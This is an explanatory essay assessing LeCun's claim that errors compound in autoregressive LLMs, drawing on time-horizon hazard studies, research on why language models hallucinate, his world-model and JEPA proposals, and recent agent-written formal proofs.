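The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, and most were around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. The table shows the success rates these values imply for workers with the same 50% horizon.

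| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| One-quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

If Hamilton's curve is right, exponential decay underestimates success on very long tasks and overestimates it on short ones. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better, though, and the two curves differ widely at high reliability. The length of task an agent completes 99% of the time is 20 times shorter on Hamilton's curve than on METR's.

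The risk of failure per minute of human work may also vary with the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly increased between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

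A more basic objection is that Hamilton's curve combines easy and hard tasks. Even if the hazard were constant within every task, the combined curve would flatten, as it does for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a combined curve with a k of 0.6 could come from tasks whose own k is 0.6 or any higher number. The hazard within each task could therefore be falling, constant or rising, and no amount of data on single runs would show which.

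Zhao's solution is to compare several runs of the same task. With a constant hazard, an agent that attempts a one-hour task twice faces the same total risk as an agent that attempts an equally hard two-hour task once. If the hazard rises during a run, the two short runs are safer because neither reaches the riskier second hour, and if it falls, the single long run is safer. The test is to measure how often two runs of a task both succeed, then find the task length at which single runs succeed equally often. If that length is less than double the original task's, the hazard is rising.

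Zhao could make this comparison because METR has published the results of individual runs. In the main analyses, Zhao found no significant sign of a falling hazard for any model. The estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five frontier models in METR's original task set, including o3 and GPT-5. This remained true when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, so that a shared technical fault could not make the two runs agree.

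The evidence from METR's newer task set was less clear. The result held for nine of ten frontier models when Zhao used all pairs of runs, and for three of the five that had enough data from different batches. It held for none of the ten when Zhao excluded tasks whose length METR had estimated rather than timed with real people.

A rising hazard would be worse for agents than LeCun's formula implies, but Zhao's conclusion depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. Runs of the same task must be independent once its difficulty is taken into account, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. The most doubtful assumption is that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a two-hour task. If two-hour tasks are harder from the beginning, as they may be, the results wouldn't show whether errors build up. To settle the question, Zhao suggests cutting the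 same task off at several lengths, running each version repeatedly, and planting errors to see whether the agent recovers.

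## What does the argument add to the debate over whether LLMs can lead to AGI?

In his 2024 Harvard lecture, LeCun used the compounding-error formula to argue that nobody can make autoregressive LLMs factual, non-toxic or controllable. A few slides later he concluded that they can't approach human-level intelligence, but he gave other reasons: LLMs have a limited grasp of how the world works, they reason and plan poorly, and most human knowledge isn't verbal.

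The formula is therefore mainly about reliability. It rules out human-level AI only if such an AI has to write long outputs without the checks and corrections that people also rely on. It is still the broadest of LeCun's arguments, because it would apply to any long text, even on a subject the model knows well. His other arguments leave more room for LLMs to succeed at work done in words and symbols.

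LeCun avoids the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). He told Manyika that human intelligence is specialised, not general, and that people who say AGI mean human-level AI.

### Why do models state falsehoods?

Compounding errors can't explain some of the simplest false statements that language models make. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer was only a few tokens long, so errors had almost no chance to compound.

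Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace such errors to two causes. One is the statistics of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They imagine using the model to sort statements into valid and false, by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Half the statements come from error-free training data and half are random errors. They prove that

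err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to make small. When false statements far outnumber valid ones, the model must produce errors about twice as often as it sorts statements wrongly. Birthdays are a hard case because each person has 364 wrong dates and no pattern identifies the right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

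The proof doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time, so the same bound would apply to a model that produced whole answers at once if it learned from the same text.

The other cause is grading. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that is 30% sure of an answer scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering and should abstain.

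LeCun's claim that LLMs can't be factual without a major redesign may be too strong. A system that answers only the questions stored in its database, and otherwise responds "I don't know", never hallucinates. The mathematics doesn't rule out an autoregressive model learning to abstain in the same way, although it would answer fewer questions.

A text that makes more claims is still more likely to contain a false one. If a biography contains 50 claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, about 39% of such biographies will contain at least one false claim. This is LeCun's arithmetic applied to claims instead of tokens, and it holds for human biographers too.

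### Which of LeCun's other arguments survive without the formula?

LeCun's argument about data doesn't depend on the formula. In an interview reported on 30 November in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he estimated that the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or about 100 terabytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and its optic nerves, at two megabytes per second, carry about the same amount of data in that time. He concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

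In the Harvard slides, the child had seen 50 times more data than an LLM. The gap has closed mostly because LeCun now assumes a tenth of the data rate for the optic nerves, and partly because he assumes about five times as much training text. If the totals are equal, the argument has to depend on what the data contain rather than how much there is. Raw bytes are a poor measure of content anyway, since one moment of vision looks much like the next, and children born blind still learn to reason.

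The more convincing case against LLMs leading to AGI is that text leaves out much of what people know about objects and movement. LeCun has recently offered evidence that the choice of data matters more than model size. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that LeCun and Randall Balestriero say they have shown that a small model trained on well-chosen data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times larger.

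Developers can also train token predictors on images and video, so a shortage of information in text doesn't by itself rule out the method. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun answers that prediction works for words because a model can assign a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary, but that nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. He is objecting to the prediction of every detail, and the objection would apply equally to a model that generated a whole video at once.

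LeCun's complaint that LLMs lack a world model also doesn't depend on the formula. At Brown University he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the results of their actions, which makes them bad at choosing actions and possibly dangerous. Experiments can test this claim about what the models have learned. Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph experiments give some support to his related complaint about planning, at least for ordinary next-token training.

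The argument from fixed computation depends more on the formula than it first appears to. A transformer does the same number of computational steps for each token, however hard the question, and LeCun infers that it has "weak representational power". But a model can do more computation by writing more tokens. In a small example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got the right answer, one.

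If both arguments held, a model couldn't succeed by changing the length of its answers, because short answers allow too little computation and long ones accumulate too many errors. But if long reasoning can be reliable, the limit on computation per token no longer limits the whole answer, though the extra tokens still take time and money.

### Would LeCun's alternative avoid compounding?

LeCun wants a system to search for an answer that minimises a cost, instead of writing the answer token by token. In his design, an encoder turns observations into an abstract representation of the world, and a world model predicts how each possible action will change that representation. The system then looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, which includes the distance from the goal and penalties, called guardrails, for unsafe states. He proposes training the world model with a joint-embedding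 predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict the representation of a missing or future part of its input, and so can ignore details such as the exact movement of every leaf. The costs are a form of energy function, which gives lower values to things that fit together better.

A world model's predictions are chained too. To plan several steps ahead, the system feeds each predicted state back into the same model. Suppose each prediction adds an error d and multiplies the existing error by L. After T steps the total error is

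d × (Lᵀ − 1) / (L − 1)

Suppose each prediction step multiplies the existing error by L and adds a new error d. If L is 1.1, the total error is over 1,100 times d after 50 steps, but if L is 0.9, it never exceeds 10 times d. Whether errors compound depends on whether the model amplifies or dampens them, and searching for a plan doesn't determine which it does. LeCun acknowledged to Manyika that accurate, detailed predictions get harder as the time span grows.

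LeCun proposes abstraction as the remedy. A high-level model that plans a trip from New York to Paris can predict "at the airport" and "on the plane" without predicting each footstep, which makes the chain of predictions much shorter. The Harvard slides also equate his design with model predictive control, an engineering method in which a controller typically acts, observes the result and plans again, so that new observations stop old prediction errors from building up.

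LLM agents can use both remedies, since they can outline a program before writing it, then run the tests and revise the code. Compounding therefore gives little reason to prefer LeCun's design. His guardrails also depend on accurate predictions, because a system that mispredicts the result of an action may judge a harmful action safe.

The best-known test on robots is V-JEPA 2, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Researchers trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. It used robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and place objects, without any training data from those laboratories. This is good evidence that the approach needs little robot data, but it is a weak test of compounding errors because moving an object is a short task.

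*Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) explains the computational burden of judging whole answers. An autoregressive model turns its scores into probabilities by summing over the V tokens in its vocabulary, once for each of the n tokens it writes. A model that scores entire sequences would have to sum over all Vⁿ possible sequences to do the same. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and an answer of 100 tokens, the autoregressive model sums five million terms, while the other would have to sum about 10⁴⁷⁰.

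The second sum is impossible to compute, but a system can skip it when it only needs to know which of two answers is better. It still has to find good candidate answers. LeCun told Manyika that most interesting search problems are intractable, and he hopes to make the search manageable by searching in a continuous space of representations.

Miranda describes the proof checker Lean as a hand-built energy function that gives valid proofs zero energy and invalid ones infinite energy. On that description, an LLM that writes proofs for Lean to check already combines an autoregressive model with an energy-based one. Miranda calls LeCun's formula "a motivation, not a theorem", and suspects that autoregressive models work in practice because large companies have spent enough on data and computing to reduce the error rate.

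### How have LeCun's predictions fared?

In March 2023 LeCun predicted that in five years nobody in their right mind would be using autoregressive models. That deadline is March 2028, and with 15 months left the prediction looks likely to be wrong. Miranda observes that agents now routinely carry out tasks with many steps, although the architecture hasn't fundamentally changed.

The 2024 slides' list of things LLMs are not good for no longer holds up well. It included reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as calculators and search engines. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher.

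The agents could recover from their mistakes because a proof checker rejected invalid steps. The result is strong evidence against the claim that LLMs need a major redesign to do long tasks, unless adding a proof checker counts as one. It is weaker evidence about long texts that nothing can check.

Mathematicians already knew how to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and the agents had to put the proof into a form a computer could verify. Other results required new ideas. In December 2026 the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that an internal Anthropic model had settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by finding a counterexample. Proof checkers accepted a formal version.

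LeCun told Manyika that a computer can check programs and proofs, so developers can train a system on them without asking people to rate each answer. This explains why models improved fastest in programming and mathematics, but it also implies that training and checking can overcome the errors that he once said would doom them.

### Do reasoning models count as LLMs?

LeCun has described reasoning systems in two ways. He told Manyika that in some systems an LLM produces many candidate answers and a separate network chooses the best, and that these are "no longer pure LLMs". In a keynote in September 2026, published as 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲：「预测像素」是伪命题，JEPA 也并非凭空而来*, he said that a network does no reasoning while it produces a single token, and that LLMs make up for this by generating far more tokens than the answer needs, a technique known as chain of thought. Under this second description,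 a model that reasons in writing is still an LLM.

The programmer who blogs as antirez objects to critics who credit recent progress to systems that are "not just LLMs". Antirez points out that DeepSeek-R1 is purely autoregressive and contains no explicit symbolic reasoning. A related model, R1 Zero, reasons about as well without having been fine-tuned on examples of reasoning.

R1 matters more to the compounding argument than systems that choose among many candidates, because it generates tokens autoregressively, as LeCun said was fatal, and its long answers are often better than short ones. If LeCun counts R1 as an LLM, it is a counterexample to his 2023 claim that the problem can't be solved without abandoning autoregression. If he doesn't, his claim that LLMs are doomed no longer covers many of the models people use.

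### What is the dispute about now?

Around the time he left Meta, LeCun debated Adam Brown, a physicist and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, in an exchange reported by the AI news site The Decoder. Brown compared next-token training to evolution, in which a simple objective produced complex organisms. He argued that LLMs solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, develop internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed, and show no sign of levelling off in their progress. LeCun granted that LLMs are useful and have superhuman knowledge of text. He still criticised autoregressive prediction, but on the grounds that the real world is continuous and too unpredictable for a method built on a finite list of tokens.

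LeCun kept to that position through 2026. In Seoul, he said the models succeed at programming and mathematics because the sequences involved are predictable, according to IT之家.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what intelligence is. In a talk to roboticists on 12 November, published in Chinese by 网易 as *LeCun：AI 研究者应放弃四条技术路线，别把重点放在 LLM 上* (2026), LeCun defined it as the ability to solve problems one hasn't trained for. He would measure it by how quickly a system learns a new task, because developers can always train for a fixed test. He said that a 17-year-old learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while companies with millions of hours of driving data still haven't built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

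The new mathematical proofs are hard to reconcile with this definition, because nobody can train a model on the solution to an open problem. LeCun could reply that the models needed vast amounts of training to produce them. That objection is about how inefficiently the models learn, and it would hold even if they never made an error in a long answer.

LeCun doesn't expect his own approach to settle the debate soon. At Brown University he said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they are on a good path to human-level intelligence.
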